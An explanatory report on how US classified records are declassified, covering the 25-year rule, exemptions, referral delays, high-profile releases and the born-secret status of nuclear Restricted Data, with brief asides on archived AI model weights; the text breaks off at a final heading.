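Classified American records of lasting value are automatically declassified at the end of the year in which they turn 25, unless the agency has obtained an exemption from the Appeals Panel in advance. Thirty-two government bodies have approval to keep at least one kind of information classified past 25 years, but only seven have approval to do so past 75. Declassification can also be delayed for several other reasons, and the least predictable delay affects records that contain another agency's secrets.

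President Bill Clinton set the 25-year rule in an executive order of 17 April 1995, which also created the Panel, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*. (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, is the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government.) Agencies had until April 2000 to deal with records already over 25 years old. Clinton later gave them until October 2001, and longer for records involving several agencies. George W. Bush then moved the deadline to the end of 2006, when the rule took effect.

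Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526 replaced the earlier order in December 2009 and is still in force. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* cited it as the source of the classification rules in August 2026. Congress has legislated separately for nuclear weapons information, but most other classification rests on executive orders, so a president could rewrite the 25-year rule without a vote in Congress.

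### Choosing a date at the start

The 25-year deadline applies to records that have not already been declassified. Under the White House's executive order, officials must declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standards for classification. They can extend the default ten-year term, but normally only to 25 years from the date of the document. Some older documents carry stamps that left the timing of declassification to the agency that wrote them. The 25-year rule now covers these documents too, so the stamps no longer keep them classified indefinitely.

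Most classification involves no new judgement about dates, because the writer of a new document reuses information that is already classified and copies its markings. Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* cites ISOO's figures for 2017, the last year with government-wide totals, which show 58,501 original decisions and 49 million of these derivative ones. The agencies' data were poor, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A writer who uses several sources must carry forward the longest of their terms. A report based on nine sources with ten-year terms and one with a 25-year term therefore takes its declassification date from the 25-year source.

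Agencies can classify some new documents for up to 50 years from the start. They keep guides for staff on what to classify and for how long. According to an ISOO notice to agencies (2025), the Panel may let an agency add an approved exemption to its guide if the information remains in active use. Staff can then apply the exemption when they create a record, instead of waiting until it approaches its 25th year.

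### What happens in the 25th year

A permanently valuable record dated March 2001, for example, turned 25 in March 2026, so it loses its classified status on 31 December 2026 unless an approved exemption covers the information in it. An exemption can keep that information classified until the end of 2051 at the latest, and a further exemption at that point could last until the end of 2076 at the latest. The Panel may insist on earlier dates.

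Agency staff can withhold exempt information only if they find it before the 25-year deadline. This gives an agency with real secrets a strong reason to review its old records.

The rule covers only records that the Archivist of the United States has judged worth keeping permanently. An agency may generally keep other classified records secret until their scheduled destruction. Records that archivists have not yet assessed fall outside the rule. If archivists decide to keep a record that is already more than 20 years old, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives the agency five years from that decision. An unassessed record from 2001 could therefore stay classified past 2026 without an exemption.

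### Nine reasons to keep information classified

To classify information, an official must show that disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security. To keep it classified after 25 years, the agency must meet a higher standard and show that release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected" to cause one of nine results listed in the order.

Each agency can use only the exemptions that the Panel has approved for it. ISOO (2026) listed every approval in an August 2026 notice, counting some parts of a department separately. The table shows how many of the 32 bodies hold each exemption at each stage. The 50-year column leaves out two special exemptions for human sources and weapons designs.

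| Exemption | Release of the information would | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reveal a human or technical intelligence source or a relationship with a foreign intelligence service, or weaken a method that agencies use, could use or are developing | 27 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | Help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | Weaken American codes or codebreaking | 17 | 5 | 1 |
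| 4 | Weaken the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | Reveal formal war plans still in effect, or parts of older plans that current ones reuse | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| 6 | Seriously harm relations with a foreign government or current diplomacy | 26 | 12 | 3 |
| 7 | Make it harder to protect the president, the vice president and others under official protection | 22 | 9 | 2 |
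| 8 | Seriously weaken current emergency plans, or reveal current weak points in systems, buildings or infrastructure | 30 | 13 | 3 |
| 9 | Break a law, treaty or international agreement that rules out automatic release at 25 years | 21 | 10 | 2 |

Several of these exemptions depend on whether the information still matters to something the government is doing, and age is only a rough guide to that. A war plan qualifies while it is in effect, and information about a weak point in a building qualifies while the weakness exists.

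The exemption for weapons of mass destruction has no such condition, which makes sense, since a method for producing a nerve agent still works after an army abandons it. The exemption also has no explicit test of marginal risk. Officials must decide whether the information would help someone make a weapon, but the wording does not require them to compare that help with what is already public. Under another provision of the order, information is not automatically declassified when the same or similar information leaks. A developer following these rules would not have to release its archived weights merely because a rival had published a similar model.

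### Persuading the Panel

An agency must apply for an exemption one to five years before the deadline. For information in the March 2001 record, that meant applying between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025. The agency normally sends the Panel a declassification guide, which describes the information, explains the harm that release would cause and gives a date or verifiable event for declassifying it. ISOO's staff review the draft with the agency before the Panel's members decide. The members can approve the guide, ask for changes, refuse an exemption or shorten it.

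According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, if an agency fails to get approval for an exemption, the exemption is invalid and the records lose their classified status. The burden of argument is therefore on the agency, so a historian doesn't have to show that a record is harmless, or even know that it exists.

The guides must identify the specific content that is sensitive. Agencies cannot exempt a type of document, such as all cables from an embassy, simply because of its type. The regulations encourage agencies to black out the exempt passages and release the rest, but do not require it, so one exempt paragraph can keep a whole document closed.

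The Panel is also less independent than a court. Its six permanent members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can add a voting member when its own information is at issue. Except for the National Archives, each of the permanent members' bodies holds exemptions or has a parent organisation that does. Their representatives have the expertise to judge another agency's claims, but also some interest in avoiding precedents that would expose their own files. The head of an agency that loses can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified during the appeal. The order does not give members of the public the same right.

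Agencies are supposed to review and update their guides at least every five years. Of the 31 guides on the August 2026 list, 22 had approval dates more than five years old, including the CIA's, from December 2018. Some of these agencies may have reviewed their guides and found nothing to change. Under the regulations, an existing guide stays in effect until the Panel approves a new one, so an agency that is late with its revision keeps its exemptions. By contrast, if an agency does nothing by the 25-year deadline, its records are declassified automatically.

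### Delays without a separate exemption for each record

An agency can ask the Panel to delay declassification for a whole file series, a set of records grouped by subject or function. It must show that the information in the series "almost invariably" qualifies for one of the nine exemptions, and explain how it reached that conclusion. It must also describe all the records in the series, including the harmless ones, and estimate their volume in cubic feet.

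The National Archives' *File Series Exemptions* describes a file series exemption as a delay in declassification, not an exemption from it. The delay normally ends within 50 years of the records' creation, although series that almost always identify human sources or key weapons designs don't need a declassification date at the outset. The delay doesn't automatically cover copies filed elsewhere, so a reader might find a paper open in one department's files but closed in another's.

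If an agency keeps a smaller group of records together as a block, the 25 years run from the newest record in it, and the agency does not have to justify the delay by the records' contents. If the March 2001 record belongs to a block that ends in 2008, it stays classified until the end of 2033. The rule resembles the British practice of counting from the end of a file, but every record in a block must date from within ten years of the oldest.

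Agencies can also get up to five more years for records that are unusually difficult or costly to review. These include fragile papers, records contaminated by hazardous substances, and electronic files that need obsolete software or have started to degrade. For records that staff overlooked, an agency may get up to three years from the discovery. It must consult ISOO within 90 days and explain how staff found them.

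The timing of referrals is harder to predict. A State Department memo may quote a CIA report, but the State Department has no authority to declassify the CIA's information. Staff must therefore identify such passages before the 25-year deadline so that the other agency can review them. For records in the National Archives, the National Declassification Center schedules these referrals. If the other agency does not decide within one year, its information loses protection. The limit is three years for records at agencies' own review facilities.

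That time limit starts only when the Center makes the record available for review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the referred information must stay classified until then. A record that waits in the queue for ten years therefore remains classified throughout, even though no agency has argued for keeping it secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls referral the main bottleneck for historical records and wants Congress to let the National Archives declassify other agencies' information itself.

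The August 2026 notice reduces the problem slightly by instructing reviewers to refer information only to agencies with an exemption that could cover it. NASA, for example, has no exemption for foreign relations at 25 years, so reviewers should not refer records to NASA on that ground.

### Fifty and seventy-five years

After 50 years, the order makes standing exceptions only for the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Agencies don't need the Panel's approval to use these exceptions, according to ISOO. Both are narrower than the corresponding 25-year exceptions. For example, at 25 years an agency can protect anything that would help someone produce a chemical weapon, but the standing exception at 50 years covers only key design concepts.

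The Panel used the human-source exception in January or June 2026 to keep a secret 1963 telegram fully classified, ISOO reported. The telegram belongs to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library. Its next deadline is the end of 2038, when it will be 75 years old.

For anything else, the order allows a 50-year exemption only in "extraordinary cases", but 28 of the 32 bodies on the list hold at least one. That seems a broad interpretation of "extraordinary", though seven of the 28 are military commands whose only such exemption covers war plans. The list also doesn't show how many records each exemption affects, and an agency could hold all nine but use them for only a few hundred pages.

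At 75 years, even human sources and weapons designs need the Panel's formal approval. Agencies have to justify each piece of information again by describing the damage from release, and ISOO says the criteria become more restrictive at each stage. Only seven bodies hold any exemption this late:

| Body | What it may protect after 75 years |
|---|---|
| CIA | Intelligence sources and methods, weapons of mass destruction, foreign relations |
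| National Security Agency | Intelligence sources and methods, codes, foreign relations, protection of leaders, matters covered by law or treaty |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Intelligence sources and methods, weapons of mass destruction, war plans, foreign relations, matters covered by law or treaty |
| Joint Staff | War plans, emergency plans and weak points |
| Secret Service | Protection of leaders |
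| US Mint | Emergency plans and weak points |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Emergency plans and weak points |

The list is so short partly because the test is stricter, but also because some of the bodies that hold earlier exemptions did not exist in 1951, the date of records that turn 75 in 2026. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, was established in 1961 and holds all nine exemptions at both 25 and 50 years but none at 75. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened in 2005 and received its first exemptions in 2026.

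The Army, Navy and State Department are more informative cases, because they have plenty of records from 1951 but no exemptions from declassification at 75 years. Either they could not meet the test or they saw no need to try. The FBI has no such exemption either, so its information about human sources is due to be declassified after 75 years. This is reasonably safe for the sources, since an informant who was 30 in 1951 would now be 105. The closure period for census answers similarly relies on people dying before the records open.

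Weapons designs don't become safer in this way. ISOO names the Army as the main agency to consult on the designs of chemical and biological weapons, yet the Army has no exemption for them at 75 years. On the face of the list, any such information of its own from 1951 loses classified status at the end of 2026 unless another provision protects it. This would not necessarily make the designs public, because other laws can still prevent release. (Most nuclear weapons designs are Restricted Data, to which none of these dates apply.)

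Records can stay classified beyond 75 years if the Panel approves an exemption. The Panel also approves a new date or event for declassification, and the regulations set no maximum period.

### Asking for a record before its date

Members of the public can ask an agency to review a specific classified record of any age, even if an exemption covers it. If the agency refuses and the requester has exhausted its internal appeals, the Panel can hear the case. An agency may also let historians read classified material without the usual official need to know it, if a senior official decides in writing that this is consistent with national security. The historians still need security clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement, so their access is restricted, much like access at the census research centres.

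In 2022 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, appealed to the Panel for a summary of intelligence briefings about al-Qaeda and related subjects. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, had compiled the 7,000-word summary from briefings given to presidents over the preceding three years. The Board wrote to President Trump in June 2026, and the National Security Council then directed the Panel to review the records, which agencies checked line by line.

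The summary and the Commission's interviews of five former officials became public on the 25th anniversary of the attacks, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026). The Commission finished its work in 2004, so the summary had not yet reached its 25-year deadline. The oldest briefings it drew on, from 1998, had passed theirs at the end of 2023.

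## Do declassification deadlines hold in practice?

Declassification deadlines have done more to get records reviewed than to make them available to readers. American agencies declassified over a billion pages in the decade after President Clinton's 1995 order, far more than in any comparable period. But presidents postponed the first deadline twice, and by 2007 the National Archives held 450 million pages that counted as declassified but that the public could not yet read.

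### More than a billion pages

Earlier presidents had also set deadlines. John F. Kennedy's 1961 order declassified some new records after twelve years, and Richard Nixon's 1972 order set a normal maximum of ten. According to James David's *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (*The American Archivist*, 2007), few records opened as a result, because compliance was essentially voluntary, the exceptions were broad and agencies applied the rules unevenly. David, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, gives the example of a 1963 study of military radio needs in the Pacific. It should have been declassified in 1975 but wasn't, and without Clinton's order it would have stayed secret indefinitely.

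US agencies declassified over 100 million pages between 1980 and 1982, under Jimmy Carter's order. Ronald Reagan then dropped most of its requirements, and agencies declassified fewer pages in the next fourteen years than they had under Carter's order. Between 1995 and 2005 they reviewed 1.5 billion pages and declassified 1.1 billion. These figures leave out almost 190 million pages that the White House exempted in 1998, including 60% of the CIA's older records.

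Clinton had expected agencies to sample their less sensitive files. Almost all agencies read every line instead, which is largely why they missed the original deadline in 2000. When the postponed deadline arrived at the end of 2006, the FBI let 270 million pages be declassified without review, the only agency known to have done so. It had obtained a permanent exemption for all its records in 1995, but stopped relying on it after a preliminary check showed that a blanket exemption was unnecessary. Automatic declassification therefore worked mainly as a threat that pushed agencies to review files they had ignored for decades.

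By 2011 the official total had reached 1.3 billion pages. David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (2013), the second study, shows how widely the results varied between agencies:

| Agency | Pages reviewed | Pages declassified | Share declassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 102 million | 86 million | 84% |
| National Security Agency* | 48 million | 38 million | 79% |
| Army | 295 million | 188 million | 64% |
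| Navy | 592 million | 371 million | 63% |
| Air Force | 108 million | 44 million | 41% |
| CIA | 170 million | 37 million | 22% |
| Justice Department | 100 million | 20 million | 20% |
| Energy Department | 15 million | 1 million | 7% |
| National Reconnaissance Office* | 1.5 million | 71,000 | 5% |

*1995–2006; the other rows cover 1995–2011.

Some of this variation is unsurprising, since the Energy Department's files contain a lot of nuclear weapons information. The review method also matters. Every agency except the CIA used "pass-fail" review, in which a single word that still needs protection keeps the whole document closed. This is faster than blacking out passages, but it releases less. Under pass-fail, reviewers at the National Archives could not declassify any of 4.5 million pages that contained specially controlled intelligence information.

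David doubts that the 1.3 billion figure is accurate. If three agencies each cleared their own part of a document, all three may have reported it as declassified, and some agencies probably counted pages that had never been classified. Both errors would inflate the total.

### Declassified but not on the shelf

After declassification, archivists still have to send some documents to other agencies, remove any that remain secret, screen the rest for personal information, describe the collection and move the boxes out of the classified vault. The National Archives got no extra staff for the 450 million pages waiting in 2007, so it had to take people off other projects.

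A second check, for nuclear weapons information, caused much of the delay. Congress ordered it in 1998 after reviewers had released some Restricted Data by mistake. A specially trained reviewer must check each series of files page by page unless the agency can show that the series is "highly unlikely" to contain such data. Few series seem to have qualified for this exemption.

In 2009 President Obama gave the new National Declassification Center four years to clear the backlog, which a recount by its staff put at 361 million pages. By the end of 2012 the staff had worked out what each group of records still needed, but had finished only 94 million pages and released 57 million, about 16% of the backlog. The Center expected to miss its deadline, mainly because of the checks for nuclear information. Most of the released material was fairly low-level, and researchers were still waiting for the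 top-secret files of the defense secretaries of the late 1950s and 1960s.

Many declassified records had not reached the National Archives. The files that Melvin Laird kept as Nixon's defense secretary were due for declassification at the end of 2006, but under the Pentagon's schedule they could not move to the archive until 2014. The CIA and the National Security Agency could hold all their records for fifty years, although the CIA put many of its declassified pages into a database at the archive much sooner. In 2011, only about half of the agencies with non-electronic records ready for transfer sent any, and the archive had no power to compel the others.

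The 25-year rule sets no deadline for this work. Archivists at the Reagan presidential library estimated in 2007 that, with the resources they had, they would need a hundred years to process all its records.

### The referral loop

Because each agency must clear its own secrets, a single document can go through several reviews. Suppose a navy report at the National Archives describes air force equipment for jamming radar. The archivist must return the report to the navy, which reviews its own information and refers the rest to the air force. The air force may then find a sentence from the CIA and refer it to that agency. These reviews often happen one after another, and the whole report opens only when every agency agrees. The Knight First Amendment Institute says it is not unusual for the State Department to approve a document and the CIA to overrule it.

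Referrals between agencies create a lot of work. In its plan for 2006, the army expected to send 35 million pages to other agencies and to review 29 million that they had sent to it. By January 2007 the archive's referral centre had finished with 11 million pages, while at least 75 million pages in the backlog needed referral. Agencies were supposed to complete the older referrals by the end of 2009, but two days before that deadline, Obama's order replaced it with the present time limit on each referral.

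Agencies could shorten the referral process without changing the law by authorising the archive's reviewers, who already have security clearances, to make decisions on their behalf. David found that few agencies had given the archive up-to-date authority in the previous ten years. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board complained that agencies were reluctant even to share the guides that explain what they consider sensitive. Without a guide, a cautious reviewer has little choice but to refer anything that might belong to another agency.

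### The Kennedy assassination records

In an Act of October 1992, Congress set a stricter deadline for records about the assassination of President Kennedy. Agencies had to gather and review all of them and publish them in full within 25 years. Only the president could postpone a release beyond that date, by certifying that an identifiable harm to defense, intelligence, law enforcement or foreign relations outweighed the public interest. An independent board oversaw the release of most of the collection in the 1990s, so the deadline mattered mainly for the documents and passages that agencies had fought hardest to keep secret.

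On the deadline, 26 October 2017, President Trump released about 2,800 records but gave agencies six more months to review the others. In April 2018 he extended the deadline to October 2021. President Biden, citing the pandemic, postponed it again to December 2022, when the archive released more than 13,000 documents. In 2023 he left the remaining withheld material to agency plans that tied release to particular events, such as a named person's death. After returning to office, Trump ordered full release in January 2025, and the archive began posting more than 60,000 pages that March, more than seven years after the original deadline.

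The Kennedy records law put the burden on agencies to justify keeping records closed, but it let the president, who is in charge of those agencies, decide whether they had done so. Presidents of both parties accepted the agencies' requests for more time. The deadline therefore looks weak, though it did force each president to decide publicly on records that might otherwise have waited in a review queue.

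The final release was careless. Trump announced it only a day ahead, and Justice Department lawyers worked overnight to review the files. The published pages contained the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, including former congressional staff who were still alive, and the government had to offer those affected credit monitoring. Declassifying the files did not make these numbers safe to publish, because they were never national security secrets. Archivists normally look for such details during the slow processing that delays public access to declassified pages.

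### The September 11 records

Records from the year of the September 11 attacks reach the 25-year deadline on 31 December 2026. The most prominent ones came out a few months before that, after a long campaign. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission asked the National Archives to open its records "to the greatest extent possible", according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026). The Board recommended early release in 2008 and 2014. In 2021 it asked the George W. Bush presidential library to review the Commission's summary of intelligence briefings. The Board's later appeal to the Appeals Panel was still unresolved in September 2025, when it published *Backlogs, Bottlenecks, and Delay* (2025).

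In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to disclose information from the government's investigation of the September 11 attacks unless they had the strongest possible reasons not to. The next year the government released part of the interview with Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, but it kept the summary secret for another four years.

*Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), a post by the Board, explains that it had requested only the summary because reviewing all the underlying daily briefings would involve a large volume of highly sensitive material from several agencies. Yet the CIA released 71 of its products from those briefings on the day the summary appeared. These were only a selection, so the Board may have been right that reviewing everything would take a lot of work. But the CIA could evidently prepare a substantial release once its director and the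 White House wanted one.

### Release at the president's discretion

A president can also open records for political reasons. On 1 July 2026 Trump told reporters he had said to Bill Pulte, his acting director of national intelligence, "You can declassify whatever you want" (Al Arabiya's *Trump* (2026)). The permission covered any records about the 2020 election, according to Reuters' *Trump urges acting spy chief to declassify records, including on 2020 election* (2026). Pulte had no national security experience, and Trump expected him to stay for only a month or two.

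A former official warned that Pulte could declassify a lot if he didn't care about exposing hacking methods, damaging foreign relationships or "getting people killed" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). The next day, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Pulte objecting to what they called a partisan exercise to support debunked conspiracy theories. On 16 July they wrote again to him and to the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency about reports that the president planned to publish intelligence on foreign interference in 2020.

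The president's authority over classification made both the September 11 release and the election plan possible. A fixed date applies equally to records that make a government look good and records that embarrass it, but a president can choose which to release. Even true documents can mislead if officials release only the ones that support their case. Congress can also order a release, but its instructions may leave agencies a lot of discretion. In a 2022 law, Congress told the director of national intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the September 11 attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service.

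### Caution and reform

Agencies have good reasons to be careful. Reviewers released nuclear weapons information by mistake in the 1990s, and nobody can reliably recall a document once people have copied it. Reviewers may also face serious consequences for releasing a real secret, but probably none for withholding a harmless page. In its 2012 report the Board described the result as a "culture of caution" that paid little attention to efficiency or managing risk. It also warned that agencies were creating petabytes of classified information every year, far more than reviewers could read line by line.

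Nobody can say with confidence whether the problem has grown since then, because the government has published no overall count of classification decisions since the one for 2017. Congress therefore has no way to tell whether a reform is working.

The Knight First Amendment Institute wants standard measurements and yearly public audits, followed by a "declassification tax". Each agency would put 10% of what it spends on secrecy, including security clearances, secure rooms and classified networks, into declassification. ISOO estimated that the government spent about $18 billion on classification in 2017, so the tax could raise well over $1 billion a year. The Institute also wants Congress to define "damage to the national security" more precisely, double the National Archives' budget, fine senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and reward staff who successfully challenge a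 classification.

The fines would be the hardest to apply, because somebody would first have to measure overclassification. More money for reviewers would help with the backlog, but much less with the referral loop, where the obstacle is a lack of authority. Letting the archive decide on old records would remove that obstacle, but its staff may know less about an agency's current operations.

David suggested some smaller changes in 2007. Agencies could black out passages in the papers of their most senior officials instead of withholding whole documents, transfer most classified records within thirty years, and publish lists of what they had reviewed. Broader proposals have had little success. In 1997 a bipartisan commission asked Congress to govern classification by statute, and Congress largely ignored the request. The current administration's management agenda does include overclassification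 as a target for reform, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances.

### Machine-assisted review

In the most encouraging trial so far, which ended in early 2023, the State Department trained software on its reviewers' past decisions about diplomatic cables and then tested it on cables from a later year. The department reported that the software agreed with human reviewers at least 97% of the time.

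That would save a lot of reading, but 3% of a million cables is still 30,000. The overall rate also doesn't show how many of the disagreements involved real secrets. Software trained on past decisions will tend to copy any excessive caution in them. Cables are also a fairly easy test, since they have a standard format and mostly concern one department's business.

Other agencies are at an earlier stage or have published less. In 2025 the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, in Maryland, was testing several models on real government data, and the CIA showed the Public Interest Declassification Board some tools that it uses to speed up its own reviews. The Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes this work but gives no error rates. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage classified information, in a memo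 that attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). The Board discussed a related Air Force project in November, according to its notice *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*.

Better software could find a sentence containing CIA information in a navy report within seconds, but under the present rules the archivist would still have to send the report to the CIA and wait for a decision.

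## Which secrets have no opening date, and how are they released?

American nuclear weapons information has no opening date. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it stays secret until officials decide that publishing it would pose no "undue risk", and they have no deadline for deciding. Age is not among the seven criteria they weigh. Officials opened research on fusion reactors between 1955 and 1959, but they still presume that the designs of long-retired bombs are secret. Closure without a date suits information that stays sensitive indefinitely, but it serves historians badly because nothing opens unless an official chooses to act.

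### Born secret

Congress called this information Restricted Data. It covers all data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the enriched uranium and plutonium they need, and using those materials to produce energy. It excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category.

Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone produces it, inside or outside the government. This is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". The lawyer Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government can therefore try to stop a publication without showing that anyone classified or leaked the information.

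Congress chose this unusual definition partly to restrain officials. Wellerstein (2022), in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, recounts that scientists from the wartime bomb project told Congress there was "no secret" to protect, since any country with good physicists could repeat the work. The first draft of Senator Brien McMahon's bill imposed almost no secrecy. Then General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, leaked news of a minor Soviet spy ring in Canada, and McMahon's committee rewrote the bill. The resulting Act of 1946 made all atomic data secret, but the new Atomic Energy Commission could only remove information from the category.

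At first the Commission could release data only if doing so would not adversely affect national security. The 1954 Act replaced that test with "undue risk", which allows more judgement, according to classification specialist Quist in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Congress wanted American companies to build power reactors, and the companies needed the data. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, officials must still declassify suitable data "from time to time" and keep the rest under "continuous review". A department could therefore comply with the law even if it reviewed a secret for seventy years and never released it.

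The government has mostly relied on private citizens to cooperate. Quist reports that in 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their research on uranium centrifuges when the Commission asked. Today the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data. A secretary first made such a decision in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

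### Two related categories

Officials can move some information out of Restricted Data without making it public.

| Category | What it covers | Who can declassify it | What opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Weapon design and manufacture, nuclear materials and their use for energy | Energy Department | A decision based on the seven criteria |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Mainly the military use of weapons, including how many there are | Energy and Defense Departments together | A joint decision based on the same criteria |
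| Transclassified foreign nuclear information | Other countries' nuclear programs | Energy Department | A decision based on the same criteria, or declassification of comparable US data |

Despite its name, "Formerly Restricted Data" is still classified. The category lets military staff use the information with their ordinary clearances. If the Departments of Energy and Defense disagree about publishing it, the president decides.

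Such decisions can be erratic. The American government has changed its mind about publishing its number of nuclear warheads more often than the danger of doing so is likely to have changed. In May 2010 the Obama administration disclosed that the country had 5,113 warheads in September 2009. No country had officially published the current size of its arsenal before, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified*. In April 2019 the Defense Department refused to release the latest count, its first refusal in years, Aftergood (2019) reported. According to TWZ's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed*, the Biden administration resumed disclosure in its first year, refused requests for the 2021, 2022 and 2023 figures, and later released all three.

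Foreign nuclear information, by contrast, leaves its category once officials declassify comparable American data, whenever that happens. This makes sense where the two sets of facts are much the same, because hiding the foreign version would protect very little. Officials could still use the ordinary rules to withhold a report that would expose an intelligence source.

### The seven criteria

The Energy Department inherited the Commission's role. Its officials weigh seven criteria, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* and amount to these questions:

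1. Is the information so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would cast doubt on the credibility of the system?
2. Would publication help someone develop countermeasures to an American weapon, or otherwise endanger it?
3. Would it significantly help potential adversaries to develop or improve nuclear weapons, produce nuclear material or use nuclear energy for other military purposes?
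4. Would it help terrorists build a nuclear weapon, produce nuclear material or use such material in an attack?
5. Would it harm foreign relations?
6. Would it benefit the public, for example through better-informed debate, education or economic growth?
7. Would it make a government program cheaper or more acceptable to the public?

The criteria have no weights or order of priority. Officials cannot classify new information if they have significant doubt about whether it needs protection. Quist notes that the 1998 version of the rules also required them to declassify existing information in cases of significant doubt, though he questions whether the Act allowed this. The current section on declassification uses the same seven criteria but omits that requirement.

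The "widely known" criterion is meant to protect the secrecy system's reputation. Officials who insist that a textbook fact is secret invite ridicule, and their staff may start to take other secrecy markings less seriously. The criterion covers facts that experts could work out for themselves as well as published ones, but it doesn't specify how many people must know a fact or how expert those working it out may be. Officials may also keep a fact secret after deciding that it is widely known, if they think another criterion matters more.

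The criterion on potential adversaries comes closer to a test of marginal risk. A fact that a hostile government can already find in a library does not "significantly" help it, so public availability counts in favour of release here too, for a more practical reason. The terrorism criterion, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2018) added "to address current concerns", has no such qualifier, so read literally it counts any help. That may be an accident of drafting, but the difference could matter a lot to anyone who borrowed the criteria for archived AI weights, because a model that rivals had overtaken might not significantly help a state but still be of some help to terrorists.

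Officials start from a list of presumptions before applying the criteria. Basic science, civilian power reactors and the dates and approximate yields of American nuclear tests are generally unclassified. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are generally secret, "whether in the active stockpile or retired". Retiring a bomb doesn't make its design any less informative, and an early, simple design might suit a beginner better than a modern one. Similarly, Claude Opus 4's weights kept all their capabilities when Anthropic stopped serving the model.

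### How fusion research opened

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present (RDD-7)* (2001) lists the facts that officials have released, usually without the reasons for releasing them. One sequence of decisions concerns Project Sherwood, a program to build a reactor that would produce energy by fusing hydrogen nuclei.

In 1955 officials disclosed little about the controlled fusion program beyond its existence, where the work was being done and that it involved isotopes of hydrogen. In 1957 they released much of the general theory and some earlier experiments, but held back any heating method that was a significant step towards a working reactor. In 1958 they cleared one device for display at a conference in Geneva, and then cleared the whole project except for devices with a weapons application. In 1959 they declassified all information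 on controlled fusion.

The present criteria came decades later, but most of these decisions fit them. Some of the techniques released in 1957 were already "widely known", in the words of the list. The 1958 exception for weapons kept secret the information most likely to help a foreign bomb program. A possible new source of energy was an obvious public benefit, and the Geneva display presumably helped American diplomacy. Opening the field also let scientists without clearances contribute to an expensive program. The other two criteria, on terrorism and the safety of American weapons, would probably have made little difference.

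Officials withheld the best heating methods in 1957, which would be harder to justify under today's rules because they forbid classifying information to restrain competition. Perhaps the officials thought a working reactor would have military uses.

Research on laser fusion, which compresses small pellets of fuel, was declassified much later. Much of it stayed secret until the 1990s, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), probably because it has more in common with weapons physics.

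### Review without a date

The Energy Department keeps guides that list which facts are secret. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* requires the department to review these guides at least once every five years and declassify any information that no longer meets the classification criteria. Ordinary secrets get similar reviews but are also subject to the 25-year deadline. Restricted Data that a review does not declassify stays closed until the next review.

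Each decision declassifies a particular fact rather than a whole file. Once officials declassify a reactor's power level, for instance, staff can release it wherever it appears, perhaps in thousands of documents. But somebody still has to check each document, and any other secrets in it stay classified. Officials seldom announced these decisions. The U.S. Department of Energy acknowledged in 2001 that, for the most part, only classification officers had heard about them.

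Anyone may write to the department to propose declassifying a fact. The Federation of American Scientists used this procedure to ask for the warhead count. A proposal must describe the information, which works well enough for a number that everybody knows exists, but a historian can't describe a secret that nobody outside the government has heard of. People with security clearances can challenge a classification, and the agency must respond within 60 days. The rules set no such deadline for answering a proposal from the public.

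The public can also ask for a review of particular documents, but the 2018 rule ended this for blueprints and other technical design papers for nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy said that reviewing them passage by passage took a lot of work and released very little information.

A leak does not declassify Restricted Data, but officials will consider declassifying the information if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. In the meantime, people with access to such data must not confirm that a published claim is accurate or even that it is classified. This applies even when the claim is all over the internet, because an official's response can indicate which claims are true. For example, if ten theories about a weapon are in circulation and an official rejects nine but declines to discuss the tenth, a foreign engineer can infer which one to study.

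### The hydrogen bomb article

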